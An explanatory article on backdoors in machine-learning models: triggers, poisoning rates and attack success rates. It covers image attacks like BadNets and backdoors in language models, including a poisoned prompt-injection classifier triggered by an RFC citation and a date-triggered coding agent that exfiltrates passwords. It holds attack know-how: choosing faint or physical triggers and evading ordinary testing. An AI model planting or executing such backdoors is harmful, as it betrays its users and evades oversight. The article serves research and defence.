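# Backdoors in distributed machine-learning models: hidden triggers, how they are planted and spread, and the case of malware classifiers

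## What a backdoor in a machine-learning model is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model do what an attacker wants whenever its input contains a certain trigger, and leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Many researchers call it a trojan. Suppose a company buys a malware filter, a model that examines each incoming file and decides whether to block it. The supplier has trained the filter to pass any malicious file that carries a secret mark, such as an unusual combination of values in the file's header. The company tests the filter on thousands of harmless and malicious files, and the filter sorts nearly all of them correctly. The tests don't reveal the backdoor because none of the files carries the mark. Anyone who knows the mark can then get a malicious program past the filter by adding the mark to it.

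The mark in this example is the trigger. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, which here is to give the verdict "harmless". For a model that writes software, the payload might be a program with a security hole.

### Training, weights and labels

A programmer could write the same exception into ordinary software in one line, and a second programmer who read the code could find it. A machine-learning model has no such line, because nobody writes its rules by hand. The model is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. For the filter, the training data would be a large collection of files, each with a label, "malicious" or "harmless". The training program runs a file through the model, compares the answer with the label, shifts the weights slightly so that the answer would come out closer,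 and goes through the whole collection in this way many times. If F_Θ is the function that the weights Θ produce, training looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

Here x_i is a training input, z_i is its label, and the loss L measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The sum is computed the same way whether or not the labels are correct. If someone adds marked malicious files labeled "harmless" to the training data, training fits the model to those files along with the rest. The trained model is a long list of numbers, and no single number encodes the rule "pass marked files".

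Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or start from weights that someone else has already trained, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pointed out in *BadNets* (2017). Users usually adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as the kinds of file that one company receives. A backdoor already in the weights may remain in the fine-tuned model.

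### The formal definition

Let F be a clean model and F_b its backdoored counterpart. Let τ be the trigger function, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger added, and let y_t be the output that the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

F_b(x) = F(x) for ordinary inputs x

F_b(τ(x)) = y_t for the inputs that the attacker wants to change

For the malware filter, τ adds the mark to a file without breaking the program inside, and y_t is "harmless". *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct label instead of F(x) in the condition on ordinary inputs. The two conditions differ where the clean model is wrong. A backdoored filter that copies the clean filter's errors satisfies F_b(x) = F(x) but not the correct-label condition. Real attacks satisfy neither exactly, so the field needs to measure how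 close they come. The paper also allows for an attacker with no single target, who maps each possible output to a different one.

Somebody usually adds the trigger to the input, as the function τ suggests, but Gu and colleagues used a broader formulation: a yes-or-no test that an input passes when it has some property the attacker has chosen. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows why the broader version is useful. The researchers fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that the trigger was one person's natural voice, which means the victim sets off the backdoor just by talking, without anyone tampering with the audio. The fine-tuned Whisper-medium transcribed 90.2% of new recordings of that person as a fixed phrase the researchers had chosen, against 1.7% of recordings of other people. These are averages over three training runs, and the 90.2% figure varied a good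 deal between them.

The field's vocabulary is not quite settled, but the nearest thing to a standard is the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They define a backdoor pattern as a transformation or insertion that triggers behaviour the attacker has specified. Their definition of a trojan adds a condition missing from the two equations, that the trigger must be rare in normal use. If one malicious file in fifty carried the mark by chance, the filter would keep missing malware unrelated to the attacker, and somebody would investigate. They also allow "trojan" as another term for "backdoor pattern", which is confusing because the trojan is in the model and the pattern is in the input, so a company can own a backdoored filter for years without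 ever receiving a marked file.

### Three measures

Researchers describe a backdoor attack with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of all training samples that the attacker has inserted or altered. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) defines these similarly and writes the poisoning rate as M/N, for M poisoned samples out of N.

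In an invented version of the malware filter, the training set holds 50,000 files, and the attacker has tampered with 500 of them. When the company tests the filter on 10,000 unmarked files, it classifies 9,780 correctly, compared with 9,800 for a filter trained on untouched data. The attacker then marks 1,000 malicious files, and 940 of them get through the filter. The table compares these figures with those from a real experiment in *Neural Trojans* by Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), who trained small networks to read handwritten digits and used images of a 4 printed in computer fonts as the trigger.

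| Measure | Invented malware filter | Digit-reading networks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 500 / 50,000 = 1% | 864 / 60,864 ≈ 1.4% |
| Clean accuracy | 9,780 / 10,000 = 97.8% | 97.77% |
| Clean accuracy without the backdoor | 9,800 / 10,000 = 98.0% | 97.97% |
| Attack success rate | 940 / 1,000 = 94% | 99.2% |

An attack success rate needs a baseline, because a filter without a backdoor also misses some malware. If such a filter would have passed 20 of the same 1,000 marked files, the backdoor accounts for only about 920 of the 940. The digit experiment has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks, one for each digit the attacker might want as the output, and averaged the results. One network's target was 4, which is also the correct reading of a printed 4, so its successes are hard to distinguish from ordinary correct classification. This has little effect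 on the conclusion because the average includes nine other networks.

The measured drop in clean accuracy depends on which clean inputs the tester picks. After the voice attack, Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that the researchers had also used in training. It nearly doubled, from 6.69% to 13.24%, on FLEURS, a collection they had kept out of the training.

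The company that bought the filter cannot calculate the attack success rate because it does not know the mark. It also has no clean filter for comparison, so it cannot notice the 0.2-point drop. Liu and colleagues compared its position with that of an engineer checking computer chips for tampering, who may have a "golden" chip known to be good. They added that people expect a neural network to make occasional mistakes, so an error does not prove malice. The invented filter made 220 mistakes on its test, and if three marked files had got into that test by accident, the total would have risen only to 223.

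### What a backdoor is not

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes an honestly trained model and searches for a change to the input that fools it. Gu and colleagues called such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. Some evasion attacks are easy to confuse with backdoors because they are universal, meaning that the same change works on many inputs. Vassilev and colleagues mention that researchers found a universal attack against the malware detector of the security company Cylance. Judging by the detector's verdicts alone, such an attack looks the same as a backdoor, since adding the change to a malicious file makes the file pass. But an evasion attacker has to use whatever change the search finds, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness and can choose an inconspicuous trigger in advance. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if evasion attacks were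 prevented, arguing that people build neural networks to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat them specially.

Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This is true of the marked malware but not of the voice backdoor, where the attacker needs no access to the input.

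Poisoning, or tampering with training, does not always create a backdoor. It may only make the model worse, which the NIST taxonomy calls availability poisoning. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers created training emails labeled "spam" and filled them with words common in legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate mail, which makes a filter useless if it happens often enough. Availability poisoning shows up in ordinary accuracy figures because it is meant to lower them. The taxonomy also lists targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few particular inputs. An attacker might use it to get one chosen program past a malware filter. A backdoor would also let the attacker write new programs later, add the trigger, and get them past the filter.

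A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code, which is different from a backdoor. Some file formats for storing models can include program instructions that run as soon as someone loads the model. Those instructions might steal passwords or install other software without affecting the model's predictions. A backdoored model can be a file of nothing but numbers, which is harmless to load but can do harm through the model's answers. A scan for malicious code would miss such a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues recommend scanning for some of the risks of using other people's models, but say that finding a poisoned model takes new methods.

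### What the attacker controls

An attacker in the weakest position controls only some of the training data. Corallo and colleagues assume such an attacker, a dishonest supplier who can alter a fraction of the samples but cannot influence the later training and does not know how the model is built. Sometimes the attacker cannot even choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit files to the threat-intelligence services that collect malware samples, but antivirus engines or other outside methods decide which files count as malicious. The attacker then has to work with correct labels, in what researchers call a clean-label attack. The poisoning rate matters most when an attacker controls only training data, because each additional poisoned sample is another that somebody might inspect.

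An attacker who runs the whole training process has far more freedom. In the setup Gu and colleagues analysed, a user sends a trainer a network design and training data, and accepts the finished weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on test data the trainer has never seen. The trainer may add samples, change the learning algorithm's settings, or write in weights by hand. The poisoning rate is hardly a constraint for this attacker, because the only check is the accuracy test, which a backdoored model is designed to pass. An outsider can gain some of this power by altering the software the trainer uses. Vassilev and colleagues give the random number generator and third-party code libraries as examples.

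Other attackers modify models that are already trained. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, took models of the kind people share publicly, derived a trigger from the network, and retrained the network to respond to it. Costales, Mao and colleagues, in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, changed the weights in a computer's memory while the model was running, which a check of the stored model file would not catch.

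Finally, an attacker can put the backdoor in the hardware. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) starts from the fact that many companies design chips but outsource the manufacturing, which gives someone in the supply chain an opportunity to tamper with them. The training data, the training run and the weights may all be in order when the change is in the circuits.

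### From 2013 to 2017

Attacks on the training of security software predate neural backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known one to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms and, like the spam attack two years later, degraded the whole system. Krčo and colleagues credit Geigel (2013) with the first hidden trojan in a neural network. Geigel trained a network on a compromised dataset and modified the code around it, so that the weights held a malicious program alongside the data for the network's proper task. A specific input caused the system to interpret that data as a program. Unlike the backdoors that researchers study now, this attack had software as its payload, which places it somewhere between a backdoor and a model file containing malware. Geigel's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan* (2014), extended the idea to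 learning without labels, where the attacker controls much less of the surroundings.

In 2017 several groups built backdoors that needed only the model's weights and no modified code. Liu, Xie and Srivastava drew on research into trojans in computer chips and on watermarking, in which the trainer of a network teaches it secret pairs of inputs and outputs to prove ownership later. Such a watermark nearly meets the two conditions of the formal definition of a backdoor, and differs from one mainly in purpose. Vassilev and colleagues call BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack. In BadNets, a street-sign classifier mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. This is compatible with the credit to Geigel, because Geigel's trojan needed altered software to run its payload, while BadNets needed only the weights.

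## How training ties a hidden behaviour to an image trigger

Gu and colleagues planted the BadNets backdoors by training a network in the ordinary way on doctored data. They copied some of the training images, added a trigger to each copy, gave the copies the labels an attacker would want, and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

### The training objective under poisoning

Suppose the training set holds n clean images and m poisoned ones, so that the poisoning rate is ε = m/(n + m). Training minimises the loss summed over all of them. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, split this sum into a clean loss and an attack loss. Dividing by the number of images turns it into an average, which for a large training set is close to

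(1 − ε)·E[loss(f(x), y)] + ε·E[loss(f(τ(x)), y_t)]

Here f is the model, x is a clean image with correct label y, and E is the average. As before, τ adds the trigger and y_t is the attacker's target. The first term is small when the model classifies clean images correctly, and the second is small when it gives triggered images the target label.

The two terms conflict only over images that could be either clean or poisoned. Suppose the trigger is a small white square and ε is 1%. If one clean image in 1,000 contains such a square, clean images with a square make up about 0.1% of the training set and poisoned images make up 1%, so about 91% of the images with a square have the attacker's label, y_t. If one clean image in 50 contains a square, the share drops to 34%, and a model that predicted y_t at every square would get most of those training images wrong. If no clean image contains a square,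 the share is 100%, however small ε is.

A low poisoning rate ε can be enough because no clean example counteracts the training signal that links the trigger to the attacker's label, even though a smaller ε weakens that signal. There is still a practical minimum, because a few poisoned images may have too little influence for training to distinguish the trigger from the other features they share.

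The model also needs enough capacity to learn the extra rule. Gu and colleagues suggested picturing two networks side by side, one doing the normal task and the other looking for the trigger, with a final part that chooses between their answers. An attacker usually can't deliver this arrangement because the user has specified the network's design, so one network has to do both jobs through its weights alone. Large networks can generally do this. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attribute the success of their attacks partly to the ability of high-capacity networks to fit their training data very accurately.

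### What changes in the last layer

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, describe how both terms can be small at once in the final layer of an image classifier. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, which we can write as h(x). The last layer gives each class i a score, w_i·h(x) + b_i, where w_i and b_i are weights for that class, and the class with the highest score wins. Suppose the trigger changes the features from h(x) to h(x) + δ. The target class t then beats another class j by

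(w_t − w_j)·h(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j)

With "speed limit" as the target and "stop" as class j, the first term is normally negative for an image of a stop sign. The middle term appears only when the trigger is present, and training can turn w_t towards δ until that term outweighs the first. If clean images vary little in the direction of δ, turning w_t barely affects their scores. Suppose a clean stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 4 for "speed limit". A trigger that adds 6 to the difference raises it from −5 to 1, so the model answers "speed limit".

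Raising b_t would also help the attacker, but it raises the target's score on every image, including clean ones. Yu and colleagues found that training produced different combinations of these changes in different networks. In some networks, the features of triggered images formed a separate cluster when the researchers plotted them. In others, they overlapped with those of clean images, so a backdoor doesn't need a clear separation in the features, though separation makes it easier to explain.

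Wenger and colleagues found that a backdoored face-recognition network's loss on clean data fell during training much as it did in a network without a backdoor. They also tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. The rates that gave a low loss on clean data also embedded the backdoor, so a trainer who chose the rate that worked best on clean data would not have prevented it.

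### BadNets on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with a small network for reading handwritten digits, which misread 0.50% of them before any tampering. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image. They checked that this corner was dark in all the clean images, so no clean image contradicted the attacker's rule.

The attack had 90 versions, one for each combination of a true digit and the wrong digit the attacker wanted the network to report. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly. In every version, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit for at least 99.91% of images containing the trigger.

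A harder version of the attack made the network label every triggered digit as the next one up, so a marked 3 became a 4. The network must still recognise the digit to do this, so it cannot give one fixed answer whenever it detects the trigger. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images and failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered ones.

The researchers then examined the filters in the network's first layer, which are small grids of weights that respond to local patterns such as edges. Some filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. These filters resemble the imagined trigger-detecting network, except that they are part of the ordinary network.

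The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. Raising their share made the backdoor more reliable but increased errors on clean images, as expected when the clean term in the objective has weight 1 − ε.

### BadNets on traffic signs

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American traffic signs and a network that finds the signs in an image and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They digitally added these to the signs in copies of the stop-sign images and labeled the altered signs as speed-limit signs.

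| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy changed little with the yellow square or the flower as the trigger. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell in all three networks, including by 12 points in the one with the bomb trigger. A buyer who looked only at the average could miss this, but one who compared each class with the same class in a clean network might notice it.

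A sticker can also cause errors in a network without a backdoor by covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured this effect in a second attack, where the yellow square was meant to trigger a randomly chosen wrong answer. The clean network classified 82.0% of the marked signs correctly, 8 percentage points fewer than without the square. The backdoored network classified 1.3% correctly, so the backdoor caused most of the errors.

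The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger added digitally during training can also work as a physical object, though one photograph is weak evidence of how often it would.

### What survived retraining in Sweden

Gu and colleagues then simulated a user who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs using only clean images. The Swedish dataset has five classes instead of three, so the user enlarges the output layer and retrains all the final layers from scratch. The user leaves the earlier layers, which extract the features, unchanged.

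The user had kept the part of the network that detected the trigger. The researchers had found three groups of neurons, late in the feature-extracting layers, that became active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded to Swedish signs bearing the trigger. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for one adapted from an American network without the backdoor. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, to 61.6%, and the other network's by 2.5 points, to 70.2%.

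The backdoor survived in a much weaker form. The Swedish network still read most triggered signs correctly, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, whether or not it was a label the attacker had chosen. The 25% drop in accuracy mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened attack, in which the researchers amplified the signals entering the trigger-detecting neurons before the user received the network. In the version they highlighted, accuracy was 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The stronger backdoor also visibly reduced accuracy on clean signs. Retraining the feature-extracting layers as well would be a harder test of whether the backdoor survives.

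### Faint patterns

Anyone who looks through the training images can see a white square. Chen and colleagues tried to make the trigger less conspicuous by mixing a pattern k into the whole image at low strength:

τ(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

With α = 0.2, each pixel is 20% pattern and 80% original image. At this strength, a cartoon cat was clearly visible, but a pattern of random noise was hard to notice. The researchers added 115 images containing the noise pattern to the roughly 600,000 used to train a face-recognition network, a poisoning rate of about 0.02%. When they applied the pattern at α = 0.5, the network identified 97.43% of the altered images as the target person. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without the attack.

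The attack was much more successful when the pattern was stronger at the time of use than in training. With the pattern at its training strength of 0.2, the attack succeeded 53.74% of the time. The attacker in this experiment therefore benefits from keeping the trigger faint in the training images, where somebody might inspect it, and making it stronger later. Chen and colleagues also tried other patterns on the finished network, and none produced the target label, so the network had learned to respond to the chosen pattern and was not simply reacting to noise.

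### Physical objects

Blending a pattern into a picture requires access to the image file, which an attacker standing in front of a camera may not have. Wenger and colleagues therefore tested objects that a person can wear. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and earrings. In the main experiment, they poisoned a quarter of the training photographs.

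With a network design called VGG16, six of the objects caused the network to identify the wearer as the target person in 98% to 100% of test photographs. The earrings worked in 69% and reduced clean accuracy to 92%. A network without a backdoor would pick the target about 10% of the time because there were ten people. Results varied with the network design, with white tape working 98% of the time on VGG16 but 81% on another network.

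The earrings failed because of their position. When the researchers digitally moved them onto the face, their success rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off the face, the sunglasses' success rate fell from 99% to 81%. A trigger has to affect features that the network uses, and face-recognition networks rely mainly on the middle of the face and make little use of information at its edge.

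Chen and colleagues had less consistent results with real glasses. They photographed five people and tested each one on a network trained without any images of that person wearing the glasses. With 40 poisoned images in the training data, sunglasses triggered the backdoor every time for two of the people, but the success rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

Inputs with physical triggers may also produce activity in the network that is not very different from that of ordinary inputs. Wenger and colleagues compared neuron activity on clean and triggered photographs and found correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. Sunglasses and bandanas are real objects that the network may already represent, so they may not need a wholly new set of neurons. The clean training photographs in this experiment showed the volunteers without any of the seven trigger objects, so no correctly labeled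 face in sunglasses contradicted the attacker's rule. Training can fit the rule as long as no examples contradict it. Sunglasses are not rare in normal use, which is a drawback for an attacker.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

The same square or pair of glasses appears in every poisoned image, which gives a defender a pattern to look for. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used a second neural network to generate a different mark for each image. This network hides a short piece of text in a picture as faint noise that depends on both the text and the picture, so the same trigger function τ adds different noise to each image.

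The researchers tested the attack on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and poisoned 10% of the training images. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images was 85.5%, against 85.8% for a network trained only on clean data. When the researchers added the noise made for one image to another, the success rate fell to 23.3%, so the network had mostly learned to respond to noise only on the image it was made for.

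On faces, however, noise generated for one image activated the backdoor when added to another 98.1% of the time, even though the noise patterns had different pixels. Li and colleagues suggest that faces are similar enough for one face's trigger to work on another, but they leave the question open.

Invisibility is also a matter of degree. By a standard measure of pixel differences, the image-specific noise changed pictures more than a blended pattern did, but Li and colleagues found their own images natural-looking and the blended pattern quite obvious, especially against dark backgrounds. A numerical limit on changes to an image would therefore be a poor substitute for human inspection here, though it may work better than inspection for other triggers.

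### Results from 2025 and 2026

The old image attacks still work under standard training. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a measurement study of several kinds of backdoor, the BadNets patch succeeded almost 100% of the time with 5% of the training data poisoned. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports success rates above 99% for the patch, blended patterns and a warping attack without a defence. The warping attack, WaNet, uses a slight elastic distortion of the whole image as its trigger, according to Corallo and colleagues.

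*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses the same three attacks, building 200 backdoored networks with each. Every backdoored network is paired with a clean one that has the same design, training settings and random seed, so only the training data differ. Researchers can therefore compare each backdoored network with a clean version, which a buyer does not have. Yu and colleagues trained backdoors into more than 5,000 networks, using 20 types of trigger and 12 designs, including vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. The triggers include the image-specific one from Li and colleagues.

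These experiments show that the 2017 principle also holds for newer designs and subtler triggers. They are weaker evidence about a typical attack on a commercial system. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the twin networks were trained with poisoning rates between 5% and 50%, far more than an outsider could easily slip into a large dataset.

Physical triggers remain an active problem. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) notes that existing methods of finding triggers look for small patches or noise spread across an image, neither of which resembles a hat or sunglasses. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes growing interest in object detectors, which locate and name the things in a scene. A backdoor in a detector can make an object disappear from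 the results.

The trigger's position and size are harder to control when attacking object detectors than when attacking classifiers. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as the trigger, trains with it at several sizes and positions, and reports that it then works anywhere in the image. Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026), in *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, make a detector label a deadly mushroom as edible by adding a coloured circle that moves with the mushroom's outline. They argue that WaNet would be difficult to reproduce in real life, and *CIS-BA* (2025) makes a similar point about digital triggers in general, because someone has to edit the image to add them. An attack that succeeds on nearly every image file may therefore be of little use against a system that takes its images directly from a camera.

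### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Gu and colleagues concluded that testing on clean validation images alone cannot detect their attack. In the digit experiment, the trigger brightens the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image, so testing on more ordinary images would never activate the backdoor.

The tester could try random inputs instead, but there are too many. Language models, which can also carry backdoors, make the count easy. They handle text in word pieces, short fragments that are often whole words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, the number of possible three-piece sequences is

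50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

If one of these is the trigger, the chance of hitting it in a billion random tests is about

10⁹ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁶

or 8 in a million. For an even chance, the tester would need about 87 trillion tests. At a million tests per second this would take nearly three years. With a five-piece trigger it would take almost seven billion.

Longer test inputs are more likely to set off the trigger. A random text of 1,000 pieces contains 998 overlapping three-piece sequences, so a billion such texts would have about a 0.8% chance of setting it off, provided that the trigger works anywhere in the text. Images allow even more possible triggers. A grey patch of only nine pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 4.7 × 10²¹ forms, not counting its possible positions in the image.

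These calculations count only exact matches, but a trained network may also respond to close variants of its trigger. This tolerance varies between backdoors. None of the wrong patterns that Chen and colleagues tried worked, whereas almost any trigger from Li and colleagues' face experiment would have worked. Ordinary text and photographs are also not random, so a common phrase or object would turn up much sooner than calculated, and an odd combination might never appear.

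The tester also has to tell a triggered response from the model's ordinary mistakes. A tester who has the weights can search more efficiently by using the model's responses to reconstruct a likely trigger instead of guessing.

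## Trigger words, dates and topics in language models

A language model generates text one word piece at a time, from an input that is usually much longer than the user's message. The software around the model may add standing instructions, earlier messages, whole files and the current date, and the model receives all of it as one sequence. A trigger can therefore be a phrase somebody types, a date the software adds, or the topic of a file the user has open.

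### From a phrase to a single word

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it obeys the attacker instead of its owner. A developer can put a classifier in front of the model to catch such text. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in this kind of classifier. The classifier consisted of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download, and an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour.

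Lelle trained the adapter on 546 texts labeled "injection" or "benign", plus some poisoned samples. These were injection texts mislabeled "benign", with the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front. RFCs are numbered documents that set out the internet's technical standards, so the phrase looks like an ordinary citation.

With ten poisoned samples, the trigger got one of the 60 test injections past the classifier, the same number as with an adapter trained on clean data. With 25 poisoned samples, about 4.4% of the enlarged training set, it got all 60 past. Accuracy on clean data was 95.7% both with 25 poisoned samples and with none.

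Between those two points, the results varied widely. Three adapters, each trained with 22 poisoned samples, had a mean attack success rate of 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes the variation to the choice of texts to poison, but the runs also differed in starting weights and data order, so any of these differences could be responsible.

None of this shows which part of the phrase set off the backdoor. The adapter could have distinguished poisoned texts from clean ones by the exact phrase, the word "RFC", the word "per" at the start, or any citation with a section number. Lelle expected it to learn the general form of a technical citation, because a small adapter could store that more compactly than one specific phrase. To find out, Lelle put 42 openings in front of the test injections and measured how many got through.

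| Opening placed before the injection | 20 poisoned samples | 25 poisoned samples | 50 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training phrase | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The phrase with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another technical authority, with a section number | 4% | 20% | 17% |
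| Another technical authority, without one | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With an adapter trained on clean data, the rate was close to zero in every row. Citations of the other technical authorities, which included the standards bodies ISO and NIST, mostly failed to trigger the backdoor, even when they had exactly the same form as the training phrase. RFC citations worked almost as well without a section number as with one. So the adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the form of a citation, and the rest of the phrase hardly mattered.

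Lelle's conclusion that the backdoor does not transfer to other authorities is a little too strong, since their 17% rate is nearly six times the rate for random phrases. The section number made no difference there either, so the transfer probably comes from the names of the authorities. The trigger also doesn't have to match the exact word pieces. Lower-case "rfc" is split into different word pieces from "RFC", yet it worked every time with the adapter trained on 50 poisoned samples.

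At 20 poisoned samples, other RFCs worked only about half as often as the training phrase. Lelle suggests that training first comes close to memorising the phrase and later reorganises around the word "RFC". A simpler explanation, also consistent with the table, is that other RFCs always shift the classifier's scores slightly less than the exact phrase does. Since an answer flips only when the scores shift far enough, the gap would show while the backdoor is weak and nearly vanish once both shifts are large enough to flip almost every text.

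When Lelle used the same phrase on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the backdoor responded to a different word, "per". Openings that began with a lower-case "per" triggered it 90% of the time, even when the rest was a random phrase, while other openings triggered it 5% of the time. Such a backdoor would go off by accident more often than one that needs an RFC.

Lelle also tried a longer trigger on the Qwen model, a claim of administrator authorisation made up mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned samples, its mean success rate was 79%. No single word was enough to activate the backdoor. The phrase still worked with a different verb or ending, but not with different capitalisation, and no opening from the other categories worked. Training determines which part of the phrase becomes the trigger, and the result depends on both the phrase and the model. An attacker can find out which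 part it is by testing the adapter before publishing it.

Random guessing would almost never produce the full RFC phrase, but a tester who thought to try any RFC citation would almost certainly set off the backdoor trained on 50 samples. A tester who tried a broad range of other technical citations would see a modest rise in errors and might not recognise it as a sign of a backdoor.

The attack's success also depended on the size of the model and of the adapter. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model from the same family, five poisoned samples gave a success rate of 58%, compared with zero on the smaller model. When Lelle halved the adapter's rank, which sets how many extra weights it has, the success rate with 25 poisoned samples fell from 100% to 53%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The smaller adapter had enough capacity for the classification task but not enough to learn the extra rule reliably.

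### Dates

A model's weights don't change after training, so they can't keep track of the date. Software therefore often includes the current date in the model's standing instructions, so that the model can answer a question about next Friday or judge whether a document is out of date. A backdoor can use that date as its trigger.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, built such a backdoor into Qwen3-4B-Thinking, another open-weight model from Alibaba. They used it as an agent that could run commands on a computer as well as write text. The training data came from 1,000 routine programming requests. They trained the model to carry out only the request when the instructions gave a date from 2015 to 2025. When the year was 2026, it was also to run a command that sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys.

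The researchers tested the finished model on separate requests at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word piece. On average, the payload appeared in 99.6% of conversations from 2026 and 0.7% of those from earlier years. The lowest success rate at any temperature was 97.8%.

At a false activation rate of 0.7%, an agent that handled 200 requests a day would send out a company's passwords more than once a day on average, possibly for years before the trigger date. Somebody monitoring the network might notice each time, so an attacker who wanted the backdoor to stay hidden would need a much lower rate. False activations were most common at low temperatures, where the rate reached 2.2%.

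The results also don't show what the model learned about dates. It could be matching the digits "2026" or treating every date after 2025 as a trigger. Both rules fit every date in the experiment, because the tests included no year after 2026. From January 1, 2027, only a backdoor that used the second rule would still activate. The RFC phrase raised the same kind of ambiguity, but here nobody has tested the variants that would resolve it.

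The backdoored model scored lower than the original on general benchmarks, in two cases by a lot:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 57% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 79% | 66% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 81% | 75% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96% | 92% |
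| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 84% | 82% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 95% | 93% |
| The researchers' own test | Programming requests that need commands | 45% | 88% |

Pallakonda and colleagues describe the backdoored model as nearly as accurate as the original on standard tests. That is fair for science and reasoning, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 24 points, which anyone comparing the two models would easily see. They suggest treating such a drop as a possible sign of tampering. However, fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks can lower other scores without any backdoor, and the paper reports no model trained on the same conversations without the malicious commands, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from the backdoor. A developer choosing a programming assistant might also miss the drop by looking only at programming scores, and on the researchers' own programming test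 the backdoored model did almost twice as well as the original.

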